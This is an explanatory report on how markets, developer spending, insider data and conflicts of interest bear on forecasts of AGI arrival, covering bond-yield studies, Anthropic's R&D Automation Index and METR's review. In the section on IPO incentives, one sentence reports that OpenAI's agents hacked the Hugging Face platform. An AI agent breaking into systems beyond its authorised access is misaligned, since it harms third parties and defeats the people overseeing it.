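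Long-term yields *fell* by more than 0.12 percentage points on average. To see whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. For 20-year Treasuries, random dates gave a result this extreme only about 2% of the time. Yields moved in the same direction unusually often around the releases, but they didn't move further than usual. That consistency surprised Andrews and Farboodi, who had expected large movements in both directions.

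At first they interpreted the fall using a formula much like the Ramsey rule, which implied that each release led investors to expect slower growth, or to think "doom" or "bliss" less likely, where bliss means such abundance that money no longer matters. They suggested that the releases might have made investors more pessimistic about AI's effects on growth. They kept this interpretation in September 2025, when they renamed the paper *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* They concluded that investors do take the possibility seriously, because news about AI moved the prices of bonds that have no direct connection with it. However, a Marginal Revolution post of the same name (2025) answered the question with "No" and then quoted the abstract.

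Andrews and Farboodi's July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields again fell, by more than 0.1 points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. This time Andrews and Farboodi also checked whether each release was good or bad news about the speed of progress. They called a release "faster" if Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system moved earlier around that time, and "slower" if it moved later.

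The falls were concentrated around the 17 faster releases. If releases had no effect, a result this extreme would occur about 0.7% of the time over the shorter window, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, and 4% over a window twice as long. A second test, which doesn't assume that developers choose their dates at random, gave 3% and 12%. Yields showed no clear change around the 13 slower releases. Bigger shifts to an earlier Metaculus date tended to come with bigger falls in yields, but this pattern disappeared over the longer window.

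Removing any one release made little difference. That matters because OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Removing certain combinations of two or three releases made the result statistically insignificant, though yields still fell. The falls in long-term bond yields remained significant after controlling for economic news and stock-market volatility. This is decent evidence that something happened around these dates, but 17 releases is a small sample.

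The split between faster and slower releases made the first interpretation harder to believe, because investors would have had to lower their growth forecasts just when AI was advancing faster than expected. The implied changes are also implausibly large. The authors calculate that each release would have cut expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or, under the second interpretation, the yearly chance of doom or bliss by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 or 2.93 points. Since a probability can't fall below zero, the second interpretation requires investors to have started in 2022 with at least a 2.93% yearly chance of doom or bliss, which is nearly 60% over 30 years. That is very hard to reconcile with the low interest rates of the time.

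The 2026 version no longer favours a single explanation. Andrews and Farboodi still think investors take transformative AI seriously, but they now say that a fall in yields is compatible with *higher* growth expectations and that their data can't settle which explanation is right. They suggest that yields didn't rise around slower releases because the news may not have been very bad. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI by 2040 rose slightly on average even around those dates.

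### Why the same movement supports opposite beliefs

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) think yields fell because investors became more optimistic. When the economy grows faster, the US government collects much more tax but spends only a little more, so it can repay its debts more easily. They use official budget estimates in which slightly slower productivity growth reduces revenue by $572 billion over ten years but mandatory spending by only $43 billion. By their calculation, an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would raise the value of the government's debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 0.7 percentage points. Elsewhere in the post, they give 1.01 points for the same scenario, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

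If this explanation were right, insurance against a US government default should get cheaper after good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in its price around the releases. Congress could also give the extra revenue away in tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s, and then the explanation would not hold.

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied bond yields around the releases of 47 models, 23 of which were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around releases of closed models and rose by about 0.1 points around releases of open ones. Across all the models, the change was close to zero. Open and closed models use similar technology, so investors may have been reacting to who would profit from it or who would need to borrow. The timing could also be a coincidence.

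Björkegren found no meaningful difference based on which way the Metaculus date had moved, although that difference is the main result of the 2026 paper. Andrews and Farboodi report similar results when they add Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open. With so few releases, the choice of models and dates can determine which pattern appears.

The table lists conclusions that investors might draw from an impressive new model.

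| What investors conclude | Effect on long-term yields |
|---|---|
| Most people will soon be much richer | Rise |
| Extinction is more likely | Rise |
| Companies will borrow more to build and use AI | Rise |
| The future is harder to predict, so people should save more | Fall |
| The economy will grow faster, but bondholders won't share the gains | Fall |
| Rich people will have more money to save | Fall |
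| Faster growth will improve the government's finances | Fall |

Yields can therefore rise because of hope or fear, and they can fall even when investors expect AI sooner. These effects could also offset one another, so investors may have learned something even if yields don't move.

The link between real interest rates and growth in the first row is less certain than the formula suggests. Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates came before faster growth in four countries, but their data start no earlier than 1985. Andrews and Farboodi cite other studies, many using short-term rates, that found a weak or even negative relationship. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For example, if AI brings medical treatments that nobody can buy today, people might save more to afford them, even though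 they expect to be richer.

Almost no direct evidence supports the second row, because no one has measured how the risk of human extinction changed in the past. The best substitute is evidence of how individuals respond to changes in their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education, which fits the idea that people who expect to die soon save less.

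### Share prices

The share prices of companies that would profit from AI are hard to interpret as forecasts, because they depend on both future profits and the interest rate investors use to value those profits. Suppose investors expect a company to earn $100 in 20 years and discount that at 5% a year, which makes it worth about $38 today. If they come to expect that AI will quadruple the profit, but the discount rate also rises to 15%, the $400 is worth only about $24. The share price falls although investors have become far more optimistic about the company's profits.

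High share prices can't be evidence that investors expect a dangerous form of AI, because extinction would make all shares worthless. They also don't necessarily mean that investors expect rapid growth. An AI company could make large profits by doing existing work slightly more cheaply than people do, which would transfer income to its shareholders without making the economy much larger.

For most of the period Andrews and Farboodi examined, neither the S&P 500 index of large US companies nor Nvidia's shares moved unusually around the 30 model releases. Investors may have expected these releases, or they may have learned more from Nvidia's sales figures.

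Shares can also react to stories about AI. In February 2026, a widely read essay by Citrini imagined a 2028 in which companies had replaced so many office workers with AI that consumer spending collapsed. The stock market fell soon afterwards, though nobody has shown that the essay was the cause. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin took the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look, but he doubted the essay's economics because somebody has to receive the income from whatever the economy produces. If the essay did move prices, investors were reacting to a forecast that at least one specialist found unconvincing.

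### Spending on data centres

Companies that build data centres are betting their own money on demand for AI. Sarma and colleagues call this an implicit forecast and put annual investment by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion. That figure is out of date. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that the four companies planned to spend about $725 billion that year. By comparison, the most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, a database of common-sense knowledge called Cyc, received roughly $500 million over a decade.

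Spending this much doesn't show that the companies think transformative AI is *likely*. Suppose a company can spend $100 billion on data centres that will bring in $600 billion in today's money if transformative AI arrives within ten years, and $70 billion from ordinary services if it doesn't. The company would expect to break even if it gave transformative AI a probability of about 6%. If it would also lose $200 billion of existing business should it stay out and a rival get there first, about 4% is enough. If ordinary services alone brought in more than $100 billion, the investment would make sense at any probability.

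The reasons Sarma and colleagues give for caution include competition and the fact that these companies have a great deal of cash and few other investments that look as attractive. They also warn that the companies spending the most are often those making the boldest claims about AI timelines. When a chief executive predicts AGI by 2030 and his company then builds data centres, the prediction and the spending count as one source, because the same people made the forecast and approved the spending. The spending suggests that they mean what they say, or at least that they expect enough demand to justify the cost, but it doesn't show that they are right. Developers also have to raise capital, which gives them a reason to sound confident.

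According to Andrews and Farboodi, a 2026 paper by Wachter and Wachter argues that the big technology companies' investment, together with industry forecasts, implies high expected growth with a lot of uncertainty. Chow and colleagues inferred from interest rates that investors don't expect such growth. Both results can be right, since the executives who approve data centres and the investors who buy 30-year bonds are mostly different people. But the two measures aren't independent. Halperin points out that Meta borrowed about $27 billion in a single bond issue and that such borrowing is probably already raising interest rates. A reader could therefore mistake a rise in rates caused by technology companies' optimism for a change in bond investors' expectations.

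Halperin thinks the next few years could resemble the late 1990s. AI companies might make a lot of money, and growth might pick up but stay far below 30%. In that case, much of the spending could pay off even if transformative AI were still 20 years away.

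## What AI developers know that outsiders do not

Bond investors and most traders have to judge AI from public information. An engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic can use a new model before its release, see how well a large training run went, and learn how much computing power the next run will get. She can also see how much of her team's research AI already does. These advantages help with different forecasts, and some last longer than others.

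### Models, training results and computing power

Developers often use new models for their own research before releasing them, according to *When AI Builds AI* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives dates for three such models at Anthropic. The company finished training the first in July 2026, the second in August to September and the third in September to October, and had released none by 5 November. By that date, its staff had therefore had access to the first model for more than three months.

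Someone with access to unreleased models can forecast the next few months' products well, and may notice a change in the pace of progress that outsiders can't see. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that the public models alone supported a reasonable case for steady progress, apart from one jump at Anthropic's Mythos. That case no longer held once internal models were included. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put Anthropic's progress at about 1.7 times its earlier rate, and adding newer, unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. An outsider who read all the public evidence correctly could still have missed part of the acceleration.

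Staff also see training results before anyone has turned the model into a product. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of these normally private figures in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. OpenAI tests it on N tokens of text that it hasn't seen and calculates:

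log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log P(each token | the tokens before it)

Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the latest models below 0.8. If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to more than 45%.

Pachocki thinks this number will remain informative as models outgrow one benchmark after another, but he stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. A model can also improve a lot without scoring better. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, scored about the same, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, because most of OpenAI's gains in that period came from later stages of training. An insider who followed only this curve would have thought progress had nearly stopped.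 The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that its test text was small.

Training results are useful for judging how strong the next generation of models will be, but much less useful for predicting when most jobs will be automated. Developers can also keep these results private for as long as they like. Pachocki says that publishing them shows competitors where OpenAI stands, which is a good reason for most companies not to publish.

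Computing power is harder to hide, because companies announce data centres to investors and the buildings are visible, but outsiders rarely know how a developer divides it between training, experiments and customers. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that safety work had taken about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development (R&D) in one week of July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Staff who know the plans for the next few years can forecast the size of future training runs, though a delayed chip delivery or a cancelled data centre can disrupt those plans.

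| What insiders see | Forecast it helps most | How long it stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | What products will do in the next few months | Usually until release; more than three months for one Anthropic model |
| Training results | How strong the next generation will be | Until the developer chooses to publish, which may be never |
| Planned computing power | The size of training runs over the next few years | Totals often become public early, but the division between uses seldom does |
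| AI's contribution to research | Whether progress will speed up in the next year or two | Anthropic published its August figure in September, but still withholds much of the detail |

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

The last row matters most for AGI timelines, because an intelligence explosion would begin with AI speeding up AI research. Public benchmarks can't measure this effect inside a company, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued in June 2026. Three months later, the company published its R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, "led" 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

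*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model rated the result on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy).

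At level 3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", which means it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint reports that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

About two-thirds of the work was therefore one step below "leads", so a modest improvement could move many tasks into that category at once. Suppose Claude did 60% of a typical task in February and 75% in August, and the rater counted Claude as leading any task where it did at least 70%. The index would rise sharply, even though Claude's share of the work had grown by only a quarter.

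Another weakness is that the rater is an AI. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and says the field has no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If the rater overestimated Claude's role equally in both months, the rise is more reliable than the 26% figure. But if staff wrote more about their use of Claude as the year went on, some of the rise could come from better records.

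The index also does not measure speed, because teams with the same index of 26% can speed up by different amounts. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of a team's time, and supervising them takes a fifth as long as doing them did. If nothing else changes, the team finishes in 79% of the original time and is about 1.3 times as fast. If Claude also halves the time that people need for everything else, the team finishes in 42% of the original time and is 2.4 times as fast.

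Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated its speed-up that September to be "at least" 1.5 times, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The index had risen 26-fold, but Anthropic wasn't yet claiming to have doubled its speed. Part of the reason may be that other steps became the slowest ones. By June, people at Anthropic were struggling to review code as fast as Claude wrote it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

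Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation group METR modelled this problem in a LessWrong post. If coding takes half of researchers' time, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding can at most double the amount of code they produce. A team that produces far more than that is probably writing code it would not have bothered to write before, so its research speeds up less than its code output grows. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

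All this makes it risky to extrapolate the index. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. But the February and August figures, 1% and 26%, fit very different curves. A straight line through them reaches 51% in February 2027. If the odds instead keep growing by the same factor every six months, as they do on an S-shaped curve, the index reaches 92% by then. Even at 100%, people would still supervise every task, and the last step to full autonomy could be much harder than the one before.

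### What outside evaluators can check

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, accepts access and computing credits from developers but no payment. Its best-known public measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a human. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. He concluded that this range was too wide for anyone to tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

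METR could say more once Anthropic gave it access to internal information. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data that outsiders never get, and internal staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times as fast. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, which an outsider could hardly have established. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but warned that this figure was very uncertain. If the contributions are additive, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace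 without AI's help.

The estimate could be too high. According to Infobae, METR warned that the benchmarks favour tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. In informal staff surveys, people using Anthropic's best internal model reported a far more dramatic effect, saying it made them around 12 times as productive, but METR treated these surveys as very weak evidence.

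In a 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on tasks done by 16 experienced programmers. As IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* recounts, the tools made the programmers 19% slower, yet they believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the slowdown reveals little about the effect of AI tools in 2026. The trial still shows that people can misjudge a change in their own work even when they see all of it.

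Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. A reader who accepts the doubling is therefore deferring to METR, which had to work largely from data that Anthropic supplied.

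METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and other internal data. It compared these with the public version and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration" (Associated Press, in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Someone who deferred to the public report would have underestimated the acceleration.

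Evaluators can also find that a company is right for poor reasons. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated R&D. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate because the staff survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement mainly on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

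Few developers have allowed this much scrutiny. Sarma and colleagues recommend that all developers monitor how much AI contributes to their research, because outsiders' estimates, inferred from indirect signs, would be far less reliable. They acknowledge that a company might refuse to go first because doing so could help competitors or attract regulators. METR's November findings cover only Anthropic, and OpenAI or Google could be well ahead of it or well behind.

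### Where the advantage ends

An insider's knowledge is most useful for forecasting the next year and things her company controls. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. If METR was still that unsure about the next year after 11 weeks with internal data, the same data can't help much in predicting obstacles in 2032, which may involve problems no one has met yet.

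Many AGI definitions also depend on what happens outside the laboratory. The LEAP milestone, for example, includes a cost limit, and some forecasts are about actual job losses. A developer knows how its customers use its models today and may see a change in demand months before economists do. But it has no special insight into how fast hospitals will rewrite their procedures, whether courts will accept a machine's signature, or how voters will react to unemployment.

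Politics can also move the date. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump rejected new rules and dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" after Amodei called for slower development. Anthropic expects its R&D figures to change if developers coordinate a slowdown. Its staff might know whether the company plans to pause a training run next month, but not whether Congress will pass a law in 2028.

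Forecasting is also a different skill from research. 80,000 Hours observes that someone can specialize in one type of algorithm and publish AI papers without being good at judging trends across the field or putting sensible probabilities on them. An engineer who changes a training method often finds out within days whether it worked. Nobody has had that kind of feedback on a forecast of AGI, so years of successful engineering provide little practice at forecasting it.

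A developer could find out which of its researchers forecast well by asking them for probabilities on dozens of internal questions, such as whether a model will reach a given score by March, and comparing the answers with the outcomes. Google could use its existing internal prediction market for this. Until a developer publishes such records, a reader who defers to an insider's forecast about 2035 is mostly trusting untested judgement.

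### Disagreement among insiders

Sarma and colleagues found that people who have seen the same data often do not even roughly agree on the date of AGI, including people within one organisation, so access alone does not settle the question. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and the company's were very unsure how to put it together. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. These people disagreed about the present, which is easier to judge than a date years away.

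CSET argues that people who expect research automation to cause runaway progress and people who expect a plateau make different assumptions about how AI research works. More data may therefore not settle their disagreement. The first group might see Claude leading 26% of tasks as an early stage of an explosion, and the second as proof that AI took over the easy tasks first. Both could correctly predict next year's index and still disagree about the decade.

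Public statements by company leaders are harder to compare, because each leader knows mainly his own company's systems and they often answer different questions. OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist, says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. That is a target for one kind of system, and a company can announce a target without expecting to meet it. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have both urged a slower pace, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta says developers should rely on independent evaluators and advisers to ensure models are safe. This dispute among current insiders reveals less about their timelines than it seems to, because two people can expect AGI in the same year and still disagree about whether to slow down.

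Some of the best-known sceptics used to be insiders. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left the company in early 2024, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. Any private information he had was well over a year old by then, and the acceleration that METR later measured was just beginning. Readers who trust his judgement should consider how the 2026 results might change his forecast, as they would with an old survey.

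Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, doubts that large language models can reach human-level intelligence. He lost access to Meta's newest models when he left, but that probably matters less in his case. He thinks the whole approach lacks something essential, so a better score from an unreleased language model wouldn't answer his objection. Current insiders have newer evidence than he does about how fast these models are improving, but they can't yet know whether the improvement will continue until AGI.

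## Conflicts of interest and selection among AI developers

Current employees have newer evidence than former employees, but many also own shares in the company whose progress they are forecasting. The dates they forecast could be too early even if they all believe what they say, although critics tend to dismiss early dates as insincere hype.

Forecasts from AI developers can be skewed toward early dates by insincerity, wishful belief or selection. An executive who privately expects AGI around 2040 might insincerely tell investors 2030. Another might honestly expect 2030, but only because he wants it to be true and hasn't examined the evidence for it critically enough. A third might have expected 2030 before he joined the company, and joined for that reason. Owning shares hasn't changed his mind, but a company full of people selected in this way will still tend to forecast early dates.

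Selection can have a large effect even when hiring looks normal. Suppose that out of 1,000 AI researchers, 200 expect AGI within five years and 800 don't. If 8% of the first group and 2% of the second take jobs at a frontier developer, the developer hires 16 people from each group. Half its staff then expect AGI within five years, compared with a fifth of the profession, even though nobody has lied or learned anything new.

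AI developers seem to attract people who think AGI is achievable. OpenAI's charter has described the company's mission in terms of AGI since 2018, which is unlikely to appeal to a researcher who thinks AGI is a fantasy. People who lose faith in a company's approach also tend to leave, as LeCun did. Agreement among the remaining staff is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the company had hired at random. They may still be right, since those who believed in large neural networks early may have had better judgement.

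Wishful belief is harder to observe, but experiments can isolate it. In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues randomly assigned people to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both sides read the same documents and earned a bonus for guessing the judge's award accurately. The plaintiffs guessed higher, even though they had nothing to gain by lying and hadn't chosen their side. The gap was much smaller when people learned their side only after reading the documents, which suggests that a stake affects how people read evidence. AI researchers usually acquire their stake before spending years reading the evidence.

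### Who gains from an early date

The financial stakes grew in November 2026, when Anthropic went public. It had filed for the listing on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). According to KRCU's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026), Anthropic sold 956 million shares at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. (The article comes from NPR, which Anthropic supports financially.) At that valuation, a 1% rise in the share price is worth about $15 billion to shareholders. Anthropic's seven founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, for at least $1.9 billion.

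OpenAI is still private. In September, Altman said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). KRCU links the IPO delay to OpenAI's agents hacking the software platform Hugging Face.

Developers also need to keep raising money. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Timeline Confirmed* (2026), an aggregator's summary of the filing, puts Anthropic's future spending commitments at $895.4 billion, mostly for computing, and its revenue in the first nine months of the year at $33.2 billion. The commitments make sense only if sales grow enormously, so the company has a strong reason to persuade investors that they will. This pressure affects sales forecasts more directly than AGI forecasts, because a very useful coding assistant could also bring in the money.

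Recruitment also gives developers a reason to forecast early dates. A researcher choosing between a university and a developer is more likely to choose the developer if she thinks the most important years of her field are about to happen there. Early forecasts put off researchers who doubt them, which adds to the selection of staff who expect early dates.

Government policy can give AI developers a reason to predict that AGI is close or that it is remote. KRCU reports that technology shares fell after the US midterm elections because investors expected the new Congress to crack down on the industry. A company that fears new rules has a reason to describe its models as ordinary software and AGI as remote. A company has a reason to say that AGI is close if it would welcome cheap electricity, government help against Chinese competitors, or safety rules too expensive for its smaller rivals.

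| Interest | Who has it | Likely push |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Founders, staff and investors | Earlier, unless an early date makes investors fear regulation or catastrophe |
| Money for computing power | Developers | Earlier |
| Recruitment | Developers | Earlier |
| Avoiding regulation | Developers | Later |
| Government support, or rules that burden rivals | Large developers | Earlier |
| Backing a different technology | Start-ups that doubt language models | Later for language models, earlier for their own approach |

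The last row applies to some well-known sceptics. A founder raising money for an alternative to language models benefits if investors think language models will stall, so his doubts warrant the same suspicion as an OpenAI executive's confidence.

### Contracts that depended on AGI

For several years, OpenAI had a more unusual reason to declare AGI early. Its deal with Microsoft gave Microsoft commercial rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the two companies tried to define AGI. OpenAI's charter described it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", without saying how to test for it. According to a report in The Information, their 2023 agreement instead defined AGI as systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to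 OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

The panel's verdict would also have ended the revenue-sharing payments, according to OpenAI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) puts Microsoft's share at 20% of OpenAI's product revenue. On sales of $50 billion a year, that would be $10 billion. The panel made a false declaration harder, but both companies still had an interest in what the public and the experts believed.

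The clause ended in April, when the companies fixed the payments through 2030. The terms Microsoft (2026) published also cap the total payments and make its licence, which runs through 2032, non-exclusive. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company no longer had to live with "the fear of them triggering the AGI clause". Readers should therefore give less weight to what either company said about AGI before the change than to what it has said since.

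A similar term may exist in OpenAI's deal with Amazon. GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* explains that Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion at first and $35 billion later. Amazon must make the second payment if OpenAI goes public or meets a milestone, which the companies blacked out in the public filing, before the commitment expires at the end of 2028. During the negotiations, The Information reported that it was an AGI milestone, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026).

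Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." This rules out deals that end at AGI, but not deals in which AGI triggers a payment. The Amazon deal could therefore still have an AGI clause, although GeekWire took his statement as a sign that it doesn't. If the milestone for Amazon's payment is AGI, OpenAI has a $35 billion incentive to reach it, or to argue that it has, by December 2028. A listing in 2027 would trigger the same payment and remove that incentive.

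### What an interested speaker can credibly say

A listener who knows that a speaker has a stake often can't correct for it by adding a few years to the speaker's date. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows why, using a model in which one person knows the state of the world and sends a message, and another hears it and acts. The sender gives up nothing by sending the message and nobody can check it, which economists call cheap talk.

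Let the state be a number t, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 (AGI is remote) and 1 (AGI is imminent). The listener wants her estimate x to be as close to t as possible. The speaker wants it to be a bit higher than the truth, by a bias b:

listener's loss = (x − t)²

speaker's loss = (x − t − b)²

Suppose b is 0.1 and both people know it. If the listener took exact numbers at face value, a speaker who knew that t was 0.5 would say 0.6. Once the listener learned to subtract 0.1, the speaker would say 0.7, and she would have to subtract 0.2. Each correction would lead him to inflate his number further, so she could never rely on an exact report.

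A vague report can. Suppose the speaker says "not soon" when t is below some cutoff a, and "soon" when it is above. The listener's best estimate after "not soon" is the middle of the lower range, a/2, and after "soon" it is the middle of the upper range, (1 + a)/2. At the cutoff, the speaker must not care which message he sends, so his ideal estimate, a + 0.1, has to lie halfway between the two:

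a + 0.1 = (1 + 2a)/4

This gives a = 0.3. The listener estimates 0.15 if she hears "not soon" and 0.65 if she hears "soon". A speaker who knows that t is 0.2 wants her to estimate 0.3. He could exaggerate only by saying "soon", but 0.65 is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is, so he tells the truth.

A third message isn't possible. For the speaker to stay honest at each cutoff, every range has to be 4b, or 0.4, longer than the one below it. Three ranges would therefore need a total length of at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and only 1 is available. So when the speaker says "soon", the listener learns only that t is above 0.3. The listener's estimate starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.65 after "soon" or falls to 0.15 after "not soon". As with the likelihood ratio, a statement against the speaker's interest moves the listener more.

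| Bias | Most messages that can be credible | What the "soonest" message reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | t is above 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 3 | t is above 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 2 | t is above 0.3 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | Nothing |

When an executive with a moderate stake says "2029" rather than "2031", the difference may carry no information, even if he knows the answer and the listener knows exactly how biased he is.

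The model applies only to insincere speakers. If a speaker sincerely believes that t is 0.1 higher than it is, he will report his belief exactly, and a listener who knows the size of his error can subtract it to recover the truth. She can correct for selection in the same way. She therefore learns less from an insincere speaker than from a sincere one with an equally large bias. In practice she doesn't know the size of either bias, and the executive doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so real forecasts are less informative than the model suggests.

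Claims can be more credible when other people can check them later, or when the speaker has several audiences. A chief executive might want investors to think AGI is near and regulators to think it is far away, and these two interests can partly cancel if he speaks to both groups at once. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons analyzed this case in 1989. Their analysis gives readers some reason to trust a company's public statements more than its private pitches to investors.

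### Bias that researchers have measured

Nobody has measured how far AI developers' AGI forecasts are off, since AGI hasn't arrived, but researchers have measured bias in similar situations.

The closest comparison comes from prediction markets inside Google, an AI developer. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied these markets and others at Ford and an anonymous materials company. The markets' squared errors were as much as 25% lower than those of the companies' own experts, but prices at Google were too optimistic about Google. An earlier study of the Google markets, by Cowgill, Zitzewitz and Justin Wolfers, found that new employees tended to bet on the optimistic side and that the bias was stronger on days after Google's share price had risen.

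These employees bet play money that they could exchange for raffle tickets, so they had little reason to mislead anyone. The optimism of new employees is consistent with selection, though inexperience could also explain it. The share price's effect on optimism is more likely to reflect wishful belief than selection, because the company's workforce barely changes from day to day.

The bias in Google's prediction markets shrank over time as experienced and successful traders bet against it and less skilled traders dropped out. This correction depended on questions that settled within months, so that traders found out when they had been wrong. A Google engineer who is too optimistic about AGI in 2032 gets no such quick feedback, so her bias could last much longer.

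Stock analysts have a more obvious conflict, because their employers may earn fees from the companies they rate. Roni Michaely and Kent Womack found in 1999 that when a bank had managed a company's stock-market listing, the bank's analysts issued more "buy" recommendations for the company than other analysts did. The shares they recommended also performed worse than those unaffiliated analysts recommended. The comparison doesn't show whether the conflicted analysts were lying or fooling themselves.

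In 2014, Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar tested whether stock analysts with conflicts of interest believe their own optimistic recommendations. Small investors tend to follow recommendations, while professionals pay more attention to earnings forecasts. An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic should be too optimistic in both. But many conflicted analysts combined glowing recommendations with relatively cautious earnings forecasts, which suggests that they were telling small investors things they didn't believe. Maureen McNichols and Patricia O'Brien found in 1997 that there is also selection in coverage, because analysts tend to start covering companies they like and drop those they don't.

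A reader could test AI executives' forecasts by comparing their interviews with documents in which being wrong would cost them money. If a chief executive predicts AGI by 2029 but signs long leases on offices for thousands more employees, he may not believe his own forecast.

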